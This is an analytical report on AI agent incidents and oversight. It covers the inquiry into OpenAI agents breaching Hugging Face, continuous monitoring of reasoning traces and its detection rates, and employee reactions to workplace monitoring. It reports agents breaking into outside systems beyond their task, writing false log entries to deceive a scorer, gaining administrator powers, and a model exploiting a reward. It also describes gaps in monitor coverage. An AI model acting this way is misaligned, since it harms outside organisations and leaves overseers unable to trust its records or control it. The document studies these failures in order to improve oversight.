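Agents commonly edited log files in their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The investigators found no case of an agent rewriting an earlier part of a transcript. Separate storage seems to have protected existing entries, but it could not correct entries that were false when recorded.

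The message board was more exposed to tampering because agents had gained administrator powers over its system by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The agents could have edited or deleted messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen no successful attempt, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

A rule on retention should therefore cover how developers record traces as well as how long they keep them. The recorder should run outside the agent's workspace and send each entry to a store that accepts additions but no changes, and the agent should have no credentials for that store. Developers should also record the time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked these times, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests, their estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but a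 few could be wrong by hours.

An independent record is the best check on a false entry. OpenAI identified its own agents partly because credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after detecting the intrusion. In the Lyon case, the university's server logs could provide the same kind of check.

The reasoning traces were also a useful check against false entries, some of which an investigator with only the tool calls and results might have accepted as genuine. OpenAI found that its models wrote very explicitly in their traces about trying to deceive the scorer. The agents seemed uninterested in altering the reasoning itself, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

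### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that OpenAI had too much control over an inquiry into its own failure. It set the dates, could redact non-public information, and could decline to invite the same people next time. They also object that three people with six days on site had to rely on a model involved in the incident. Some want a body with legal powers like those of air-accident investigators.

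The investigators concede that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts, and they made changes in response. However, they stand by their substantive conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They point out that OpenAI answered their questions, shared more data when they asked and brought them in while its own investigation was still under way.

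The published findings suggest that OpenAI did not use redaction to hide the worst of the incident. It let the investigators report that hundreds of its agents had joined the attack and that many knew it was out of scope. Most of the redactions the investigators describe cover technical details, such as how much computing power the agents could use, but OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained the main model.

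The investigators produced an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour over about a week, but they did not investigate the company. The limits on scope are a bigger problem than the redactions. Investigators know what a redacted passage contained and can say whether it mattered, but they may never see the evidence on a question that is out of scope.

The case is still a valuable precedent because it shows that a developer can give outsiders more than a thousand raw transcripts within weeks of an incident. That makes it harder for other developers to claim that such access is impractical. But OpenAI chose to share the transcripts, and another developer could refuse.

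### How OpenAI's report differs

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that the investigators published their 91-page report. Neither side had confirmed the other's account. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The two reports give different main motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to understand the scorer, since they could already generate the flags. METR and Redwood told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that nearly all the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate. If they are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

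OpenAI's and the investigators' accounts of altered records also differ. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors used logs other than those transcripts. OpenAI should explain which records it was describing so that investigators know which copy to trust.

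OpenAI's report covers a much longer period and includes several missed warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident managers did not yet understand the message board's significance.

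OpenAI also looked for causes in its stored records of past training. It reviewed reasoning traces, actions and outputs from millions of runs, and found that some agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were not meant to use. Both behaviors became more common during training that contributed to the main model. OpenAI could not have found this if it had kept only the traces from the attack.

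Even together, the two reports leave some gaps. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators say only that the instructions restricted each agent to one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

Other questions were outside the terms altogether, so any answers come only from OpenAI:

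- Was the attack part of a wider pattern, and did the agents attack other targets?
- How did training produce this behaviour, and how could OpenAI correct it?
- Would the agents have caused more serious harm in other circumstances?
- How far did agents get into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July?
- Did OpenAI respond properly to the early warnings?
- Would its normal safeguards have prevented the attack, and will its new ones work, including the monitoring that it says would have caught the activity before the breach?

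To settle most of these questions, investigators would need traces from earlier training runs, records of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and a secure way to run the deactivated model again. More time with the same 1,300 transcripts would not have settled them.

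## What does continuous monitoring of reasoning traces involve, and what does it catch?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and both then extended their monitoring to far more of their agents' work. Continuous monitoring has to find incidents, whereas an investigation like the one at OpenAI begins with a known one. Software therefore reads a large number of runs and passes a few to people. In tests, the software detects much more when it can read the reasoning trace. Its performance on real activity is less certain, because most of the figures come from the developers.

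### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Most monitoring of internal agents happens offline, after the agent has acted. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published anything about how they do it.

The table combines OpenAI's incident report with Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Everything in it is self-reported.

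| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus before the incidents | Internal coding agents | Internal coding agents, plus a sample of evaluation transcripts |
| Coverage since | Training, evaluations and coding agents, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools | "Most other forms" of internal work by frontier agents |
| What the monitor reads | Available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity | Transcripts offline, attempted actions in high-risk evaluations |
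| Speed | Notification within 30 minutes of a flag, as a goal | Offline review afterwards, or a block before the action runs |
| Response | Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | The classifier ends the task and alerts a person |
| Retention of flagged records | No period given | No period given |

OpenAI's 30-minute target starts when its system flags a concern, so the company could meet it even if the monitor took a day to detect the problem. GovAI therefore wants developers to report the delay between an attack and its detection. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several of the company's computing clusters in under 13 hours, so a monitor that read transcripts once a day could have missed the chance to stop them.

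Anthropic's new classifier works faster, blocking an action before it runs if an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, which it modified to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Anthropic also admits that it accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which could make the traces less useful to any monitor.

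Some problems show up only in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring of entire runs, and then restored limited access.

### How Anthropic's incidents escaped monitoring

Anthropic's three incidents occurred in a test environment run by another company, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's monitoring did not reveal them at the time. Anthropic investigated in July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and reviewed 141,006 stored runs. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and what the models' reasoning traces showed.

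According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August risk report, notes that all the cyber incidents behind the increase happened in a part of the company's operations where it sampled only 0.2% of activity.

If the 0.2% was a random sample of runs, any one harmful run had a 1 in 500 chance of being in it. But if 700 agents misbehaved, as at OpenAI, the sample would have about a 75% chance of containing at least one of them. A small sample can therefore reveal widespread misbehavior, but it would probably miss a single agent like the one in the Lyon case.

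The risk report also acknowledges that the monitoring system doesn't cover some agents and is too easy to disable. One incident involved an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated offline monitoring. Anthropic is now building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The report covers events only up to 15 July (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), so it can't show whether the August changes closed these gaps.

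Monitoring has caught problems in training. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing the model writing notes to an imagined reviewer and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as tasks that models could pass by cheating. Such faults can affect thousands of runs, so they are easier to find than a single harmful run. Anthropic could also fix them before the model learned more from them.

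### How OpenAI tests whether a monitor works

To measure detection, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built 13 evaluations for OpenAI, with 24 test environments between them. Each evaluation uses one of three ways to establish the right answer:

| Type | Example | What the monitor must detect |
|---|---|---|
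| Intervention | A medical question, with and without the patient's own diagnosis | That the patient's opinion influenced the answer |
| Process | A physics problem with only three known routes to the solution | Which route the model took |
| Outcome property | A coding task that a model can pass only by cheating | That the model cheated |

The score, which Yong and colleagues later used, multiplies the share of real cases flagged by the share of innocent cases cleared. A monitor that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

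Intervention tests have to account for the fact that a model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose it picks option D on 25% of attempts without a hint and on 85% with a hint that points to D. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must explain at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. The researchers can't tell which ones, so they give the monitor full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of those D answers. They deduct marks when it reports an influence in runs that had no hint or where the model chose another option.

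The researchers then varied what the monitor could see. Its performance was middling when it saw only the tool calls, tool results and final answers. It did significantly better with only the reasoning trace, and best with the full record. When a weaker model monitored a stronger one, the weaker model's detection improved faster with extra thinking time if it could read the trace.

Results varied widely around that average. In one test, models judged whether the writer of a personal anecdote had behaved badly, and some changed their verdict to agree with the user. Monitors rarely found evidence of this in the trace. Monitors also missed cases in which a model's tools had failed and it falsely claimed to have finished the job, probably because a model can tell such a simple lie without writing out any reasoning. In the other tests of misconduct, the researchers found few misses, and those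 seemed to come from faulty labels. That is encouraging for catching misconduct like the Hugging Face attack, which took a great deal of planning.

Detection also improved when the researchers questioned the model afterwards, for example by asking whether it had used the hint, particularly when the monitor could read the new reasoning as well as the new answer. A developer could ask such questions only when a monitor raised an alert, which would avoid using computing power on every run. But the model would still have to be available, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deactivated the main model before the outside investigators arrived.

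In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues corrected a flaw in the intervention scores (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). They had run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, which was so few that chance alone could create an apparent effect. The new method uses 18 runs of each kind to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor. In a test of whether models answered badly on purpose, this removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in training. The old method had been scoring noise there, because the model had mostly stopped giving bad answers on purpose by then.

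They also added scores from the full set of tests to the system cards of four older models, so outsiders can follow the trend. The most recent of these models is GPT-5.4. The later GPT-6 Astra was harder to catch from its trace than its predecessor, but easier to catch from its actions alone. The advantage of reading traces may therefore be smaller for the newest models than the original study suggests.

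### Why test results may not hold in use

The tests contain far more misconduct than ordinary work does, much of it because researchers instructed or tempted the model to misbehave. OpenAI warns that the tests may not be realistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that the results may not apply to misconduct outside them.

False alarms are especially hard to predict from these tests. The process tests don't measure them, and some of the sabotage tests wrongly counted it as a false alarm when the monitor flagged a model that had tried to cause damage and failed. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use and say that false alarms have not been a big obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's coding agents, but they call this observation anecdotal and did not measure the rate. They also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which might interpret other OpenAI models more easily.

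A monitor's detection rate also measures only one part of the system. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful conduct), but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

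An invented example shows how quickly losses add up. Suppose that a developer monitors 95% of its agents' runs, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones, later filters pass on 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.55

The developer could truthfully advertise 90% detection and still act on only 55% of the harmful runs. GovAI therefore recommends publishing the share of activity that monitors cover, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, and the share that reviewers then escalate. It adds that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

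### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI says that if its current trace monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's timeline makes this plausible. After the company rebuilt its package store, an agent first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and an agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. The monitor would have had more than three days to detect the activity, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

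OpenAI's report does not explain how the company tested this claim. It gives slightly more detail about a different safeguard called auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say how many transcripts it used. The experiments support the idea that a model could have recognised the attack, but they did not test the trace monitor or its paging system.

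The trace monitor was not running because OpenAI had concentrated on coding agents and had not extended the monitor to this kind of research. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. That was a good reason to disable a filter that blocks hacking, because the filter would have lowered the score, but not to go without a monitor that only reads the trace and alerts a person. The monitor would not have changed the score unless someone stopped the run.

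There are two reasons to be cautious about the claim. OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what the attack looked like, so this attack is an easier test than the next one will be. The report also omits how often the monitor would have paged staff on an ordinary day. A monitor that pages the security team every hour would also have caught the attack, but the team might have stopped paying attention to its alerts.

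Paging staff would also have helped only if they had responded correctly, and they had let the same evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June. The alert on 19 July that finally led OpenAI to its agents came from a security tool that detected unusual account activity without using reasoning traces. OpenAI's new rule is that teams should pause a run unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes, and it might therefore have helped as much as a better monitor.

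Monitoring during training might have given an even earlier warning. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the main model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant while the more serious kind had risen sharply, so counting only total alerts would have missed the rise.

An outside evaluator could test OpenAI's claim by running the monitor, without further changes, on stored traces from all of June and July. The evaluator would record when the monitor first flagged the attack and how many innocent runs it had flagged by then. This test is possible only if OpenAI has kept the ordinary traces as well as those from the attack.

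### A thousand alerts for nine harmful runs

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents complete one million runs a day, ten of them harmful. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it correctly flags nine runs a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
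|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | 1,000 | 998,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,009 | 998,991 |

Reviewers would receive 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine, or 0.9%, would be real. Yet on OpenAI's scale this monitor scores 0.90 × 0.999, or about 0.9, which is close to perfect. The score leaves out how common misconduct is so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates, but a reviewer's workload depends heavily on how common misconduct is.

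Ten harmful runs in a million is a plausible assumption. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million if each incident was a single run. Those runs are a poor guide to ordinary work, but even at that rate only 19 of about 1,019 alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate makes a much larger difference. At the 5% rate used in Yong and colleagues' experiments, reviewers would receive about 50,000 alerts a day. With ten harmful runs in a million, half of the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless run in 111,000.

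If each alert took ten minutes to check, 1,009 alerts would take 168 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. Many would take longer, since some of the Hugging Face transcripts were several million tokens long. Reviewers who see 111 false alarms for every real one may also start to expect false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flawed training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

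A second automated reader could reduce reviewers' workload. If it passed on eight of the nine real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 58 alerts, of which about one in seven would be real. The developer would miss one more harmful run, but reviewers would have far less to read. The second reader may make the same mistakes as the first, so the developer would need to test the two together.

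Monitoring reduces privacy even though people read only about 0.1% of the runs, because that still means 1,000 innocent transcripts a day, or 365,000 a year. The transcript from the food wholesaler's agent might well be among them, because the agent wrote in step 5 that its login opened personnel files. A reviewer who opened it to check that the agent had obeyed the rules would also learn about the driver's hospital stay and the clerk's remark about the manager.

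The developer could show reviewers the type of alert and the flagged passage first, and let them open the rest only if they still had a reason for concern. In the wholesaler's case, the passage and the tool log would be enough to close the alert. This would not work for every alert, because reviewers can recognize some misconduct only by seeing the whole run.

How long the developer keeps flagged records matters just as much. Anthropic's customer terms allow it to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. If the developer in this example kept every flagged transcript that long, it would eventually hold about 737,000, more than 99% of them from innocent runs. It would be better to delete most false alarms soon after a reviewer closes them, and keep a small random sample so that someone else can check the reviewers' decisions.

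### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. These outsiders have continuing access, so they could check a monitoring system month after month. Anthropic is further along, since METR's team began work there in October.

Progress at OpenAI is less clear. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered one incident, so it does not fulfil a promise of ongoing access.

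METR should be able to read the raw traces of Anthropic's internal agents and publish what it finds, within the agreed limits on redaction. It can check the monitoring of those agents, but not the alerts from an agent like the wholesaler's, because it cannot see customers' data.

In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring for weaknesses and found several new ones, according to rud.is. Anthropic had fixed some of them by its August report, which withholds details of the remaining weaknesses from the public. With continuing access, such an evaluator could check whether the fixes worked and whether the monitoring covered new kinds of agents. The evaluator could also collect the figures GovAI asks for, including how many planted attacks reviewers dismiss.

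The reported terms cover what METR may see and publish, but don't mention any power to stop a run or order a change. If METR's staff found that nobody had answered a serious alert, they could warn Anthropic immediately and criticise it publicly later, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop the agent.

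## How do employees respond when their work is monitored?

On average, employees under electronic monitoring report slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction, and they do not perform better. Some also hide how they work. These findings matter for reasoning traces because an agent's transcript also records the person who used it. If employees respond to logging by telling their agents less or switching to unlogged tools, a retention rule could leave investigators with less evidence.

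### What a transcript shows about its user

The transcript of a programmer's session with a coding agent shows colleagues how she reached the decisions in her finished code. It includes the instructions she changed twice, the password she pasted by mistake and the basic question she would have been embarrassed to ask a colleague. It may also show that she approved a risky command late at night without reading it.

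The model's reasoning can include remarks about the employee using it, because an agent often has to guess what its user knows or has misunderstood. "The user seems to have confused the two databases" is useful to the agent, but it is also a judgement on the employee, who may never see it if the product shows only a summary.

An investigator has to read an agent's instructions to find out whether it exceeded its authority or did as it was told. A manager who reads the same lines could use them to decide who gets promoted. If the food wholesaler's clerk learns that the manager can read the remark about who made the mistake, the clerk may well type less next time.

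### What monitoring does on average

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines the results of 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people. It expresses each result as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Groups | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | How the studies measured it |
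|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | Employees' own reports |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | Mostly employees' own reports, sometimes pulse rate |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | Mostly measured output, such as speed or correct entries, or ratings of calls |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | Reports by employees or their colleagues |

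These effects are small. Suppose that 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees rate their stress, and the scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, about 54 of the monitored employees would score above the midpoint of the whole group, compared with about 46 of the unmonitored employees. Siegel and colleagues caution that even a small effect may matter if people are monitored for hours a day over many years.

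The result for performance is the most solid of the four, because it rests mainly on measured behaviour and has a narrow confidence interval. The result for stress is harder to interpret, because the correlation between monitoring and stress was zero in laboratory studies but 0.16 in workplaces. The laboratory studies may understate the effect, since students making paper aeroplanes for a few minutes have little to fear from being watched. But simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest for employers to monitor and may be stressful anyway, so the workplace figure could overstate it.

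Siegel and colleagues also looked for conditions that change the effects of monitoring. Monitoring was more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction when employees had performance targets (a correlation of −0.25) than when they had none (−0.08). Its correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 when it did not. However, all 11 groups without feedback were in laboratories, and three of the four with feedback were in workplaces, so the difference in stress may reflect the setting more than the feedback.

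A second, larger meta-analysis reached similar conclusions. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) covered 94 groups and 23,461 people. They found that monitoring increases stress and found no evidence that it improves performance.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) is an early version of that work, so its figures are provisional. It covered 73 groups and found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks. It also breaks the results down by the purpose employers gave for the monitoring.

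| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20 | 0.05* | 0.15 |
| Helping employees develop | 0.20* | Too few studies | No studies |
| Safety or administration | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16* |
| No stated purpose | −0.27* | −0.07* | 0.19 |

\* The confidence interval includes zero, so the true effect could go either way.

In the attitudes column, only the difference between safety monitoring and performance monitoring is statistically significant by the researchers' own test, and the safety figure comes from only three groups. Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between purposes, although they had too few studies of monitoring for development to test that purpose properly. It is therefore reasonable to think that employees accept monitoring for safety more readily than monitoring for appraisal, but the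 evidence is weak.

The purpose of monitoring made no clear difference to employees' stress. An AI developer that honestly promises to read transcripts only for safety might cause less resentment among its staff, but they probably won't forget that someone may be reading.

### Workers who hid their best methods

The strongest evidence on hiding comes from a Chinese factory that had 65,000 employees and made mobile phones and similar devices. A researcher placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Only the researcher and the students could see notes that identified anyone, and the students revealed who they were at the end of the month.

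Their new colleagues taught them two ways of doing the job. Workers followed the official instructions posted at each station when a manager or customer came near, and used a faster method the rest of the time. In one task, they were supposed to attach and scan bar codes one at a time, but when nobody was looking they scanned a whole roll of stickers before attaching them. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid the faster method because explaining it to managers took time and could get them into trouble.

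The factory's records also became less reliable. A whiteboard in front of one line showed the workers meeting their target exactly, hour after hour. A student who watched the man responsible for the count concluded that he was writing down the target without checking the real number.

In 2009, the researcher tested whether less observation would help. He randomly chose two of 16 similar lines and had the factory hang a curtain around them for five months. Managers could still walk in, and the computer system still recorded output and quality.

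| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtain | After the curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Two curtained lines | 216 | 240 |
| Fourteen other lines | 219 | 218 |

The simplest comparison puts the gain at about 25 units an hour, or 12%. Comparisons that allow for lasting differences between lines put it at 15 to 17 units, or 7 to 8%. Workers probably didn't produce more just because they knew they were in a study. The night shift believed that the curtain was there for the day shift, and its output still rose, from 212 to 247.

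In interviews, workers attributed the improvement to being able to fix small problems without waiting for an engineer, try out new methods before defending them to a manager, and stop wasting effort on lookouts and pretence. The researcher called the result a "transparency paradox" because managers who could see everything learned less about how the work was done.

Two lines in one factory are a small sample, and assembling data cards has little in common with research on AI. The workers also said their shortcuts caused no quality or safety problems. If an engineer's shortcut is to let an agent run commands without approval, the agent could do a lot of damage before anyone sees a drop in quality.

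The false whiteboard is probably the closest parallel to a reasoning trace. A log can be complete and still mislead if the people who contribute to it know who will read it. An engineer might write a cautious instruction for the record and tell a colleague out loud to ignore it. Someone reading the transcript could then think the agent had exceeded its instructions, though it had done roughly what the engineer wanted.

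### Does monitoring encourage rule-breaking?

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring employees can increase the misconduct it is often meant to prevent. They began by surveying about 100 US employees, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022). Those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, which Thiel told BRINK News ranged from sabotage and theft to lateness and slacking off.

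A survey can't show that monitoring caused the misconduct, because employers may monitor more closely where they already have a problem. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They told half that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Cheating was more common among those who expected surveillance. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the researchers chose who expected surveillance and observed the behaviour themselves.

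They attribute the result to a loss of agency. A person who feels controlled may also feel less responsible, as though preventing misconduct were now the observer's job. Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022) reports that feeling fairly treated can reduce the effect.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 for counterproductive behaviour, which fits this account but also shows how modest the average effect is. If the explanation is right, an engineer at an AI developer who knows that a monitor reads every agent's trace may check the agents' work less carefully, assuming the monitor will catch anything serious. The monitor would then have to find problems that the engineer used to find.

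### Surveillance by software

At OpenAI and Anthropic, software reads far more transcripts than people do. Employees may find this more intrusive than having people read their work, even though most of what they type will never reach a colleague. Schlund and Zitek (2024) found this reaction in four experiments with 1,195 participants, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*.

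In two of the experiments, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored and evaluated them. Those in the algorithm group performed worse and criticised the surveillance more. In the other two, participants recalled surveillance from their own lives or imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under algorithmic surveillance and expressed a stronger intention to resist it, for instance by leaving the job. The first pair measured behaviour, but only during a short task. The second recorded only what people said they felt and planned, and people often stay in jobs they say they would leave.

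In the call-centre experiment, participants felt less controlled and less inclined to resist when the researchers said the algorithm was meant to help employees develop than when they said it was meant to evaluate them.

A trace monitor has yet another purpose, since it is meant to detect misconduct by the agent. The developer can fairly tell its staff this as long as flags about an agent do not end up in the performance review of the employee who used it. If they do, employees have good reason to see the monitor as a system for evaluating them.

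### When monitoring helps

Some studies have found benefits, mainly when employees learn something from the monitoring. Carroll (2006) combined earlier studies of electronic monitoring used to give feedback and found that it was associated with better performance. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave used call-quality scores collected over time in a real workplace and found that employees performed better when supervisors assessed them more often. The supervisors didn't set the frequency at random, however, so something else may explain part of the link.

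Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between monitoring with feedback and performance, and couldn't rule out zero. They also cite an experiment by Gosnell and colleagues in which airline captains saved fuel when monitored, especially when they had a specific target. Fuel use is easy to measure and depends directly on what the captain does. It is much less clear which measure of its researchers' work an AI developer would want to improve by reading their transcripts.

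Safety monitoring had the best results in the 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.16 with performance. This category includes police body cameras and video of how people do a job. An AI developer could use traces similarly. If several engineers' agents fail because the instructions leave out the same detail, the safety team could tell everyone about the omission without naming anyone.

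How the employer uses the results seems to matter as well. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises research in which close monitoring harmed job satisfaction more when employers used it to punish people, or when it was continuous or unpredictable. Developers need continuous monitoring if they want to stop an agent before it breaks into another company, so they have more reason to be careful about punishment.

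### How far the findings apply to logged AI use

None of these studies included employees whose conversations with an AI agent were logged. Siegel and colleagues finished their search for studies in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of their data came from students in laboratories or staff in call centres. An AI developer's researchers, by contrast, are highly paid, can often find another job and may well believe that their agents need watching. These researchers could accept monitoring more readily than call-centre staff do, or resent it more because they are used to autonomy.

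Call-centre software counts and scores calls, whereas a transcript contains a person's half-formed thoughts. In the 2020 analysis, the attitude most clearly linked to monitoring was a sense of invaded privacy, at 0.34, although only four groups measured it. The same researchers regard monitoring of thoughts and feelings as the most invasive kind, and a transcript comes closer to that than a count of keystrokes does.

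Three reactions seem plausible, and each would damage the record in its own way:

- **Self-censorship.** The clerk asks the agent to find out about the payment but leaves out the manager's mistake and the audit. The agent then has less context and may do the job less well, and an investigator can no longer see why the request was urgent.
- **Unofficial tools.** The clerk puts the question to a chatbot on a personal account. The wholesaler then has no transcript at all, and the driver's hospital stay may now be in the records of a company with which the wholesaler has no contract.
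- **Performance for the log.** An engineer adds "follow all security rules" to every prompt so that the transcript looks good, whether or not she wants the agent to slow down and follow them.

The SEC's penalties against firms whose staff used unpreserved messaging channels show that people will use unofficial tools to work outside an official record, even in an industry with strict rules. Their reasons are unclear, since a personal phone may simply have been more convenient.

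Unofficial tools are less of a threat to the most important records. An engineer can ask a personal chatbot for advice, but she can't easily use one to run thousands of agents on her employer's computers. A developer can therefore make sure it logs the runs with the most access, even if it misses some of the ordinary conversations around them. Anthropic's risk report described an incident involving an employee whose AI use nobody had logged, so developers can't assume these runs are being logged.

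### The legal test in Bărbulescu v. Romania

European human rights law allows employers to monitor communications but limits how they do it. The main case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007, it recorded his messages for about a week and then accused him of breaking the ban. When he denied it, the company produced 45 pages of his messages, including some intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

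The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts should ask six questions about an employer's monitoring:

1. Did the employer clearly tell the employee, in advance, that it might monitor communications, and how?
2. How far did the monitoring go? Reading content is more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom, and it also matters how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results.
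3. Did the employer have a legitimate reason, and a weightier one if it read the content?
4. Could it have achieved its aim in a less intrusive way?
5. What were the consequences for the employee, and did the employer use the results for the purpose it had given?
6. Did the employee have adequate safeguards, in particular against the employer reading content without prior notice?

The Romanian courts had not properly examined several of these points, including whether the company had warned Bărbulescu that it might read the content of his messages. The judgment binds governments and their courts, so an employee of a private company would rely on it in a case under national law.

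The test fits agent transcripts fairly well. A clerk who read a line about "monitoring IT systems" in the wholesaler's staff handbook would hardly learn from it that a manager could read every request and the agent's comments on it. A developer whose monitor reads the full content of every session does badly on the second question. It has a strong answer to the third if its agents are capable of attacking other companies, but a weaker one if it applies the same monitor to staff who only use a chatbot to polish emails. To answer the fourth, it would have to explain why reviewers need the whole transcript when a flagged passage and the tool log might be enough.

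The court applied the same questions more leniently in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had used hidden cameras for ten days after large, unexplained losses, then dismissed the cashiers it had filmed stealing. The court accepted the lack of notice because the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had limited the filming in time and place. A developer with good reason to suspect that an employee is using agents for sabotage could make a similar argument for a short, targeted review, but couldn't easily use the case to justify secretly monitoring everyone.

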